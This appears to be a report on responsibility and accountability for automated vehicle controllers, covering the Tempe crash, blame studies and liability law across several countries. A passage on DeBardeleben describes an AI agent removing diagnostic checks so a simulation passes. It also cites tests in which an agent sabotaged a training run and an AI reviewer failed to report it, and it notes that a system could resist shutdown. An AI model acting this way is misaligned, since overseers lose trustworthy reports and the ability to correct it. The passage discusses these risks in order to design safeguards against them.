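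The more important question is how responsibility shifts when control does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and that her authority should not exceed her ability. When a car takes control from a drunk driver, she loses authority over what it does next. She is still responsible for driving drunk, but if the car stops on a railway crossing, the people who designed the manoeuvre must answer for that.

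An alert driver whose car nudges her back into her lane can cancel the correction by turning the wheel, so she keeps much of her authority and her responsibility. But if a car hands back control two seconds before a crash, the driver probably cannot use that authority in time. A company should not be able to pass responsibility to her by returning control that late.

In an interview with Diemel (2019), Cavalcante Siebert says that an autonomous car has no time to ask its driver whether to brake, but that people should always be able to trace a machine's decision back to a human one. For an emergency takeover, the human decision must come earlier, when someone sets the conditions for taking control. A controller that overrules its user can therefore meet the four properties if its makers accept responsibility for those conditions and the driver knows them.

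Narayanan's controller does fairly well on traceable links because Narayanan chose and published its settings himself. It does badly on the moral domain because it does not account for the driver's autonomy.

### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

When a person is held responsible for more than they can control, the problem is the opposite of a responsibility gap. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

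The best-known candidate for a case in which no human was in control is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car was driving itself, with one operator aboard to take over if necessary.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded its record of her movement whenever the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. The software identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then waited another second to respond because of a built-in delay meant to limit false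 alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving.

The operator had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture, its poor supervision of operators, and Arizona's lack of oversight. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier.

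In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, writing after the charge but before the plea, think the legal process used too narrow an idea of control, which focused on the person who could have intervened. They would also assign some moral blame to Uber, which chose to test features on public roads before the features were safe, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

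The operator was only partly a moral crumple zone. Her job was to watch the road and she had several seconds to brake, so she deserved some blame. But people are bad at watching a machine when they seldom have to intervene. Those who programmed the delay, disabled the emergency braking and left one person to supervise the car had more influence over the danger than she did, and none of them faced criminal charges.

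Any driver knows that people cross roads away from crossings, so the Tempe crash does not support the argument that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. The accident inquiry also identified human decisions that contributed to Herzberg's death. The problem was more how the criminal process chose among the people responsible than a shortage of them.

### How people assign blame

The public may also focus too much on the human when assigning blame. In experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. In some versions the human drove and the machine could intervene, and in others the roles were reversed. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine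 less.

This suggests that people would blame a car that overrode a careful driver and hit someone, but would mainly blame the driver if she carelessly drifted towards a cyclist and the car failed to correct her. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation in shared-control cars. However, the participants judged short written stories, and a jury that heard weeks of evidence about a company's decisions might decide differently.

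How responsible people feel for their own part depends on how much choice they seem to have. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of the drone getting into trouble, then had up to seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

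People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else and felt they had done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. People with one option also made better and faster decisions in the first nine situations, which is unsurprising because the available action was always correct. Cutting the options from six to two did not measurably improve accuracy, so in this experiment the support improved decisions only when it removed the choice.

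The findings on how people judged the machine are less clear. The paper's summary says that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Faas and colleagues also suggest that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, since they rated it as responsible. That may read too much into the word "responsible", because people also call a storm responsible for a power cut without treating it as a moral agent.

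They conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains, and they warn against offering pseudo-choices. In the tenth and final situation, the drone crashed whatever people did, but those with two or more options still felt more responsible than those with one. A carmaker could take advantage of this by offering a driver two useless options just before a collision, and she might blame herself for a death she could not have prevented.

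## What accountability adds to the case for trust

Having to answer for a crash to someone with the power to ask questions is different from feeling responsible for it or taking the public's blame. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, divides this relation between an actor and a forum into three stages. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a journalist.

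Suppose a driver deliberately leaves her lane to avoid debris, her car steers her back, and it hits a motorcyclist. The carmaker is the actor and the road safety regulator is the forum. In the first of Bovens's three stages, the carmaker informs the regulator by handing over the car's sensor records and explaining when the car takes control and why its engineers chose those conditions. In the second, the regulator questions this account. It might ask why the software treated her steering as a mistake, or whether test drivers had complained about similar corrections. In the third, it passes judgement and could order a recall or conclude that the engineers' choices were reasonable. For Bovens, the relationship counts as accountability even if the regulator imposes no penalty, as long as one was possible.

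His definition rules out some things that resemble accountability. If the carmaker publishes the crash data, it is transparent but has not agreed to answer questions. If it pays the motorcyclist's family on condition that they ask no questions, it has compensated them without explaining anything. The car itself cannot be the actor, because its ethics-aware controller has nothing to lose if the regulator finds the rule it applied unacceptable. The controller might still record which rule it applied, which would help the carmaker explain the crash.

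### Two controllers with the same risk

Suppose two controllers each cause one serious injury in every million takeovers, and everyone knows this figure exactly. The company behind the accountable controller must explain each injury, correct the fault and compensate the victim. The company behind the orphaned controller has closed, and nobody has taken on its duties. The figure already includes the effect of any corrections, since otherwise the accountable controller would become safer over time and the two risks would no longer be equal.

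Suppose a driver faces the same chance of injury with either of two controllers, only one of which is accountable. She already knows the risk, so accountability cannot change her forecast of harm. If trust were only a forecast, she would have no reason to trust the accountable controller more.

She still has reasons to prefer it, one of which is redress. If an injury cost her $500,000 in care and lost earnings, the accountable company would pay, whereas with the orphaned controller she would bear the cost herself. If one takeover in a million causes such an injury, this protection is worth only 50 cents per takeover, but it could save an injured driver from financial ruin.

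The other reason is recognition, since an inquiry could establish that she was right to leave her lane and the car was wrong to stop her. Without one, her neighbours might go on believing that she caused the motorcyclist's death. Bovens observes that after disasters such as plane crashes, such a public process can let victims voice their grievances and let those responsible explain themselves.

Whether redress and recognition are reasons to *trust* the controller depends on what trust is. If trust means accepting vulnerability, a person has less vulnerability to accept when the company will pay for her care and explain what happened if the controller injures her. But if the company would do this only because a court would force it to, she can rely on it to pay without trusting it, just as women can rely on an employer who treats them well only because he fears the law without trusting him.

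The motorcyclist never chose either controller, so for him accountability affects whether the company was justified in exposing him to the risk at all. A company wrongs strangers if it exposes them to a danger, even a small one, and deliberately prevents them from questioning it afterwards.

### When nobody knows the risk

Drivers rarely know exactly how risky a controller is, but accountability can give them evidence about this. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to take care. A forum can also force it to disclose problems and correct them.

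Knowing that companies face liability can give a driver a reason to expect less harm, even if she learns nothing about the technology. Suppose half of the companies that operate controllers are careful and cause one serious injury per million takeovers, and the other half are careless and cause four. A driver who cannot tell them apart faces an expected risk of 2.5 per million. If liability drives 80% of the careless companies and none of the careful ones out of business, 50 careful and 10 careless companies remain of every original 100, and the expected risk falls to (50 × 1 + 10 × 4)/60, or 1.5 per million.

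The result depends on how well liability works:

| Careless companies driven out | Share of remaining companies that are careless | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 20% | 44% | 2.33 |
| 50% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 80% | 17% | 1.50 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.14 |

If the 80% became careful instead of leaving, the risk would fall further, to 1.3. But liability could also increase the risk, because small, careful companies might be unable to afford insurance that large, careless ones can. If 40% of the careful companies left and only 20% of the careless ones, the expected risk would rise to 2.71. Forcing companies out of business makes drivers safer only if it removes a larger share of the careless companies than of the careful ones.

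The 80% figure is invented, and liability may deter much less carelessness than that. Suppose a fault will cause ten injuries that cost $2 million each, and repairing it would cost $12 million. If every victim wins compensation, the company pays $20 million, so the repair saves it money. If only half of them do, it pays $10 million, and leaving the fault alone is cheaper. A law can therefore make a company liable for every injury and still give it no financial reason to fix the car. Bovens found very little systematic research comparing the effects of different accountability arrangements in government, so that field had no well-tested figure to use either.

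Disclosure can help even if liability deters nobody. If inquiries revealed which companies were careless, a driver could choose a careful one and lower her own risk to 1. A pedestrian benefits only if the careless companies improve, lose customers or lose their permission to operate.

Correction matters most after the first accident. Suppose a software fault injures one person a month. If a regulator makes the company fix it within two months, about two more people will be hurt. If nobody can make the company act and it waits two years, about 24 more will be.

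Accountability adds less evidence once a controller has a long record. Suppose a company completes a million takeovers without a serious injury. A careful company has about a 37% chance of doing this, and a careless one about a 2% chance. The clean record alone would reduce the driver's expected risk from 2.5 to about 1.14. If she also knew that liability had driven out 80% of careless companies, the figure would be about 1.03. Liability would then reduce the expected risk by only about a tenth of a point, compared with a full point when she had no record to go on.

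So accountability should matter most for new controllers and for those that act only in rare emergencies. It may matter again after a major software update, because the old record describes software the car no longer uses.

### Machines that have nothing to lose

Liability affects how a machine behaves only through the people who build and run it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this leaves something missing when the machine acts. The paper is about AI agents that operate scientific computing systems, but its argument also applies to cars.

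One of its examples is an agent assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, which might hide the fact that the physics had gone wrong. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that it could damage her career if anyone found out, and this affects her decision before she makes it. The agent has no career, and if its shortcut comes to light, engineers can retrain it or restrict its access, while the laboratory deals with the damage. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

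Better foresight would not remove the asymmetry, since a machine can predict a harm without having a stake in avoiding it. DeBardeleben is also wary of giving machines something to lose, because a system designed to protect its own future might resist being shut down or hide its defects.

DeBardeleben recommends limiting what a machine can do and making its actions easy to review and reverse. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. These safeguards should be stronger when the machine could do more harm or when its actions would be harder to undo. A second AI model as reviewer may not be enough. He cites simulated tests by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI reviewer that shared the objection did not report it.

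One reply is that company liability already provides accountability. An autopilot doesn't need to be accountable itself, for example, because its manufacturer and the airline answer for it. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but says that liability has to lead to preventive controls before the machine acts. Who pays after a failure is a separate question from "what keeps this action from going through under uncertainty".

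The reply is more convincing for a lane-keeping system than for the computing agent. Engineers choose the conditions for a lane correction long before any driver drifts, so anything that makes them more careful affects every correction. In the same emergency, the threat of punishment may not influence a human driver much more than it influences the system. A driver two seconds from a crash is probably not thinking about the courts, and if the law made her safer, it did so earlier, when she decided not to drink. The computing agent, by contrast, may find a shortcut that none of its designers considered, so making them more careful may not prevent it.

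Liability also has to reach the right people inside the company. The engineers who chose a threshold may have left by the time a court awards damages, and an insurer may pay them. Bovens explains that forums often hold a whole organisation to account because this saves them from working out which of its members did what. He thinks it is morally better, though harder, to judge individuals on what each contributed. Company liability can match the pressure on a human operator only if the company passes that pressure on to individuals, for example by making a particular manager answer for the decision to launch and giving her the power to delay the launch.

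A human pilot also risks her own life by being aboard the aircraft, and no court can create that stake for a machine or its maker. But wanting to survive does not guarantee that a person will perform well. A machine with no interest in survival may still drive better than a drunk driver who has a strong motive to stay alive. The difference in accountability is a reason to add safeguards around a machine, but it is not evidence that a human would do the job more safely.

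Some of DeBardeleben's safeguards would need adapting for emergency takeovers, which leave no time for a person to approve each correction. Designers can instead limit the correction's force and duration in advance, and require two independent sensors to agree before the car acts, as in Boeing's repaired 737 MAX software. The car can record each takeover for someone outside the company to review.

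DeBardeleben also recommends audits over long periods, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose three software updates together raise the force a driver needs to cancel a lane correction from 20 newtons to 30. Each update might look harmless, but an auditor who compared the first version with the latest would see that cancelling a correction now took 50% more force.

### Whether trust requires accountability

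A passenger in a small aircraft sees the pilot lose consciousness. She doesn't know how to fly, but she can press a button to start an automatic landing. Suppose she knows that the manufacturer has gone bankrupt and that nobody will compensate her family or explain what happened if the landing fails. If she has a 5% chance of landing the aircraft herself and the system has a 90% chance, she should press the button, since the bankruptcy doesn't change either probability. Even if she knew far less about the system, she should press it as long as she thought the system was more likely than she was to land safely.

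Much of her evidence that the system works probably comes from accountability at an earlier stage, since a regulator approved it and its engineers expected to answer for failures. But a thousand successful landings by a system whose makers answered to nobody would also be good evidence, so her confidence could have had another basis. Trust between people does not always need a forum either. Someone can reasonably trust a friend to keep a secret, even though no tribunal would hear the case if the friend told it.

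The regulator that approved the landing system had more choices than the passenger. It could have refused approval until the manufacturer bought insurance that would outlast a bankruptcy and arranged for someone else to keep its records. Refusing would have delayed the system without forcing anyone to choose between an unaccountable machine and near-certain death. A regulator can therefore reasonably make accountability a condition of approval, even though the passenger would be foolish to insist on it.

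Accountability alone does not make trust reasonable either. Suppose a lane-keeping system seriously injures 50 people per million takeovers and prevents far fewer injuries. Its maker has unlimited insurance and pays every victim within a week. Prompt payment is better than a long court case, but a driver would still have no good reason to let this system steer, because money cannot bring back the dead or fully restore someone's health.

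Insurance can weaken a maker's incentive to improve its system. If a carmaker pays a fixed premium of $4 million a year however many people its cars hurt, making them safer doesn't lower its premium. The maker has more reason to fix a fault if the premium rises with each injury. Others can also see from a high premium that the insurer considers the system dangerous.

*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal by Trentesaux and Rault in which an autonomous train would contribute to its own insurance from the money it earned. Injured passengers could then receive compensation. But the arrangement would not by itself oblige anyone to explain the accident, and the premium would give no one a reason to take more care unless the train's owners or designers also bore the cost.

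Payment is only part of accountability in Bovens's sense, so a better test is a company that does everything he describes. It answers every question honestly, accepts the regulator's judgement and works hard on repairs, but nobody yet knows how to make its cameras find lane markings under snow. The company may deserve trust as an honest business, but its controller still fails the competence condition on snowy roads. A good regulator would order the company to switch the system off there, but until then accountability would not protect anyone on those roads from the controller's next mistake.

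### How accountability can backfire

A company that must pay for its mistakes has a reason to hide them. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, gave regulators an incomplete account of a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage engineers from writing down their doubts, because a victim's lawyer might later find what they wrote.

Suppose admitting a fault costs a company $1 million, and getting caught hiding it costs $20 million. Hiding the fault saves money on average if the chance of discovery is below 5%. If lawmakers raise the cost of an admitted fault to $5 million and change nothing else, that threshold rises to 25%. Harsher liability can therefore lead companies to hide more faults unless inspections and the penalties for concealment increase too. Regulators could also be more lenient with companies that promptly report near misses, which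 would preserve the information needed to prevent crashes.

Another danger is that the wrong party gets the blame. Frasheri and colleagues report that the main argument against making machines accountable is that designers would use them as scapegoats. Supporters reply that developers cannot always predict what a learning machine will do. This unpredictability is the usual argument that a responsibility gap exists, but blaming the machine would not fill the gap, because a machine cannot compensate anyone or be deterred. The worry about scapegoats dates back to at least 1996, when Helen Nissenbaum listed people's readiness to blame the computer as one of four barriers to accountability in computerised societies. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) revisits the four barriers for systems that learn from data.

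People who are told that an AI system cannot be at fault do not necessarily shift the blame to its maker. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors, each judging two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping scam and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. They then divided it again after being told that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault.

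In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI. When they could no longer do so, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to show how common the problem is, and none of the cases involved a vehicle. But a small shift could matter a great deal to a victim. A victim who is 5% at fault for her own $100,000 loss receives $95,000 under one American rule and nothing under a stricter one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover their full entitlement from any company or user that failed to take reasonable care with generative AI.

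Workers may also expect to take the blame. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed while its crew did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For non-emergency driving, 21 named the crew on board, 8 named the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 named the fire department. One participant would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. The survey was small and asked for opinions about responsibility, not about the law, but it suggests that a clear rule could reduce acceptance if it assigned responsibility to the wrong person.

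Accountability can also make companies too cautious. Suppose a takeover system saves 100 lives a year and causes 5 deaths, and its maker pays $5 million for each death it causes. The maker could restrict the system to the clearest emergencies, where it would save 40 lives and cause 1 death. The maker's bill would fall from $25 million to $5 million, but 56 more people would die each year. Courts and regulators can reduce this incentive by also asking companies to explain crashes that a reasonable system would have prevented.

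Bovens warns that too many overlapping demands for accountability, or overly strict ones, can turn a government agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy and make it less able to learn. A carmaker's engineers could likewise spend so long documenting each decision for different regulators that they have little time left to study near misses. This risk is a reason to choose a few forums with real powers rather than have none.

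### Experiments on accountability and trust

Whether people actually trust a machine more when someone must answer for it is a separate question, and few studies appear to have tested it directly. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) calls accountability a foundation of user trust, but as part of a conceptual framework, not as an experimental result.

The closest evidence from driving is a survey experiment in China. Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023), in *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution*, described a crash like the one in Tempe to 1,524 people and asked how they would divide liability between the driver and the manufacturer. They then told each person a randomly assigned decision by the local authority. People were less willing to buy an automated car if the authority had put more liability on the driver than they thought right. Lower trust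 accounted for part of this effect, as did negative feelings and a view of the crash as less acceptable. Putting less liability on the driver than people thought right had no significant effect.

This suggests that an unfair division of liability can deter buyers, but that carmakers may not attract more buyers by offering to take on extra liability. The comparison is not perfectly random, because whether a decision was harsher than a participant preferred depended partly on the participant's own views. For example, someone who wanted the manufacturer to bear all the liability could never receive a decision that was too lenient towards the driver. Someone was liable in every version, so the experiment did not test whether having an accountable party increases trust.

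In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system had calculated their welfare payment. The actor who had to explain the decision varied between the AI, its developers and the officials who operated it. The forum overseeing that actor varied between groups of political leaders, experts and citizens. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

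Trust was about 0.1 points higher when humans had to explain the decision than when the AI did, and about 0.3 points higher with officials than with developers. It was about 0.2 points higher when citizens oversaw the system than when experts did. These differences are small, but nothing went wrong in the scenario, and the researchers expect larger differences after a failure. The preference for citizens may be partly specific to China, where the researchers think people see experts as close to the government. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that approval by independent experts will reassure the public, even if experts are better at finding faults. Here too, every version of the scenario included someone who had to explain the decision.

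The fire station survey found that trust can change while views about responsibility stay much the same. Staff trusted an autonomous ambulance less in emergency driving than in ordinary driving, but 30 of the 34 named the same party as most responsible in both. They may have been thinking mainly about whether the ambulance was competent to handle an emergency.

A more direct experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is under way and due to run until December 2027. Participants forecast demand for a product, with or without help from an AI tool. The researchers separately vary participants' trust in the tool and their accountability for its errors, then measure how much participants rely on its advice. This should help separate the effects of trust and accountability, which are easy to confuse, but the trial makes users accountable rather than the company behind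 the tool. To test the two-controller case, researchers could show all drivers the same safety record for the controller, tell only half of them that the maker must answer for mistakes, and compare how many in each group leave the controller switched on.

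## How accountability works in law and in practice

Telling drivers that a carmaker must answer for its controller's mistakes is honest only if a court or regulator can make it do so. By the end of 2026, several governments had adopted or proposed rules for this. The rules differ in who has to answer, to whom, on what evidence and with what consequences:

| Channel | Who answers | To whom | Main evidence | Possible consequences | Status at the end of 2026 |
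|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | An authorised company | The transport secretary and the courts | Company data, interviews, searches | Penalties, loss of authorisation, prison for concealment | Main scheme not yet operating |
| California's notices and permits | The manufacturer | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Police notices, incident reports, a safety case | Limits on a permit, or its loss | Notices in force since July 2026 |
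| China's draft traffic law | The carmaker, while a Level 3 system is active | Traffic authorities and courts | Whether the system was active | Liability for violations and crashes | Draft |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including software makers | An injured person, in a national court | Documents the court orders the company to disclose | Compensation without proof of carelessness | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
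| US product liability | Usually the manufacturer | A judge and jury | Documents and data from the lawsuit | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | In use, mainly under state law |

Britain's Act and California's rules cover only vehicles that can drive themselves without anyone watching the road. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which sets out the permit rules, excludes cars whose systems only assist a driver or improve safety. A car that steers its driver back into her lane therefore falls outside both schemes. The EU directive and US product liability law cover that car because they apply to products in general.

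### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every self-driving vehicle to have an authorised company with general responsibility for ensuring that it drives safely and legally. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances. The scheme's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

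While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light, she commits no offence. Her immunity covers only how the car drives, so she can still break the law by being drunk. She loses that immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.

The Act also requires that, when the car hands back control, it give her enough time to take over, keep driving safely while she prepares, and handle the situation safely if she never responds. Her immunity normally ends when that time runs out. But if the car gives up control without a proper warning two seconds before a crash, she is not guilty of a driving offence that results from what the car did earlier, provided she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. This makes it harder for a company to use her as a moral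 crumple zone.

The transport secretary can demand information from the company, order it to send employees for questioning and, with a warrant, search its premises. Withholding safety information can bring up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident and an incident of that kind then killed or seriously injured someone.

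Staff can go to prison when their company withholds information. The company may have to nominate a person responsible for its information, who shares its guilt unless she took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who agrees to the concealment is also guilty. Both face up to five years in prison for sharing in the company's offence, while anyone who destroys or alters evidence could face up to 14. These penalties threaten individuals, which company liability often fails to do. However, the offences only cover concealment. A company that honestly reports a dangerous design can lose its authorisation or pay a penalty, but nobody goes to prison under these sections.

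The transport secretary can order the company to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users. Injured people can also turn to insurers. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that a 2018 law made insurers responsible for compensating victims of automated vehicles, so a victim need not begin by proving what was wrong with the software. The investigative powers still apply to a company that has given up its authorisation, which helps with orphaned controllers, although a bankrupt company may have no money to pay.

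Almost none of this protects anyone yet. The transport secretary cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles, and a consultation on a draft closed only on 9 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closes consultation*. TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the full regulations. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since commencement regulations took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, but these permits do not bring the user-in-charge's immunity into effect.

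### California's notices and permits

Until July 2026, California police could not ticket a driverless car because traffic citations had to go to a licensed person. *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how San Bruno officers saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but had no one to cite.

California's AB 1777 changed this. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, an officer who sees a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance recording the alleged offence, time, place and number plate. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours and may contest it. The DMV then reviews the incident. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the department can restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem.

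News reports often call these notices tickets, but the section sets no fine. The notices carry weight because a company's permit is at stake, and the permit matters far more to a large company than the price of a traffic ticket. California has since added a financial penalty that will apply when a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Companies must already be able to clear their cars from an emergency area within two minutes of an official request.

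The notices also depend on an officer seeing the violation. If a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus on a street with no police, a parent's video might prompt the DMV to investigate, but the video alone is not enough for a notice.

The most important enforcement action since July was a restriction on Waymo's permit. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo replied that the Route 101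 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The DMV acted on a repeated and specific failure within six days, without waiting for somebody to be hurt and despite Waymo's low injury rate. But Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars and changed its software after similar mistakes in the spring, and that correction had not worked. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

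The department could act quickly partly because it could restrict only part of the service. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets, with more than 1,000 taxis in Los Angeles alone. A regulator that could only shut down the whole service might have hesitated longer.

California also requires some accountability before a company launches. To get a permit, most manufacturers must test for 50,000 miles on public roads, submit a safety case and show that they can pay court judgments. The safety case has to supply most of the evidence, because the test mileage proves little on its own. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, it would take 5,500 times as much driving without a death to show that a car is no deadlier than a human driver.

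### Level 3 liability in China's draft law

China is considering a simpler rule. Huang (2026) reports in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that the government appears inclined to make the carmaker liable for violations and crashes that occur while a Level 3 system is active.

This would be easy to apply when a car is plainly driving itself, but harder while control is passing back to the driver. If the system switches off when the driver touches the wheel and the car crashes a second later, a literal reading would make her liable for a danger she did not create. The final law will need a rule for those seconds, like the one in Britain's Act, and a reliable record of when the system was active.

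Liability may also affect whether carmakers offer these systems. According to National Law Review, some have already retreated from Level 3 because a late request to take over or an unresponsive driver could expose them to claims. If they withdraw because they cannot make hand-backs safe, liability is working as intended, but drivers could lose a useful system if the only reason is that courts are unpredictable.

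### Compensation and evidence in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, so for some years two cars of the same model may fall under different laws.

Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury and certain other losses caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Software counts as a product, so a company that supplied a car's controller can be liable alongside the carmaker. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. It cannot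 use this defense if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

The rules on evidence may help victims most. A motorcyclist hit by a car that corrected its driver's steering has no access to the software. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that a defect caused her injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

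The duty to disclose covers evidence the company has. If the car never recorded why it took control, there may be no document to withhold, so no presumption based on withholding it. A company could gain from recording less unless other rules require it to keep records.

Manufacturers may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. In the mirror case, the company would have to show that the defect was undiscoverable given that knowledge, not just that its engineers had not thought of mirrors. This would be difficult because it is well known that reflections can fool cameras.

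### The United States and the Tesla verdict

The United States has no federal law on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require safety cases from manufacturers and strengthen NHTSA's authority, but it would not set liability rules, and victims could still sue under state law. National Law Review reports that the bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 and still had to clear the full committee.

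State laws do not always fill the gap. Florida law treats an active automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but Legal Reader points out that this does not settle who should be accountable after a collision, because several companies may have contributed to the fault. ArentFox Schiff's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that courts will rely on ordinary product liability until Congress acts.

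The best-known verdict concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and struck a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The impact killed her and seriously injured him.

Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was still responsible for driving. He was also pressing the accelerator, which Tesla argued had overridden the system's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It calculated the award as follows:

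| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of that compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $242.6 million |

Tesla owes about $243 million, and 82% of that is punitive damages, which punish a defendant and discourage others. The remaining $42.6 million is Tesla's one-third share of the victims' losses, and is what Tesla would owe if an appeal court removed only the punitive damages.

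The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, and no appeal ruling is known, so the award may not be final.

The lawsuit forced Tesla to defend its design in public, but the verdict came more than six years after the crash and depended on evidence that was hard to get. Tesla said it could not find the car's record of the collision, and an expert working for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the record. A family without the money for such an expert might have lost.

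Most claims never reach a verdict. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a deadly crash involving its Full Self-Driving system. A family can receive money years sooner through a settlement than through a trial, but a settlement doesn't have to include a public finding about what went wrong.

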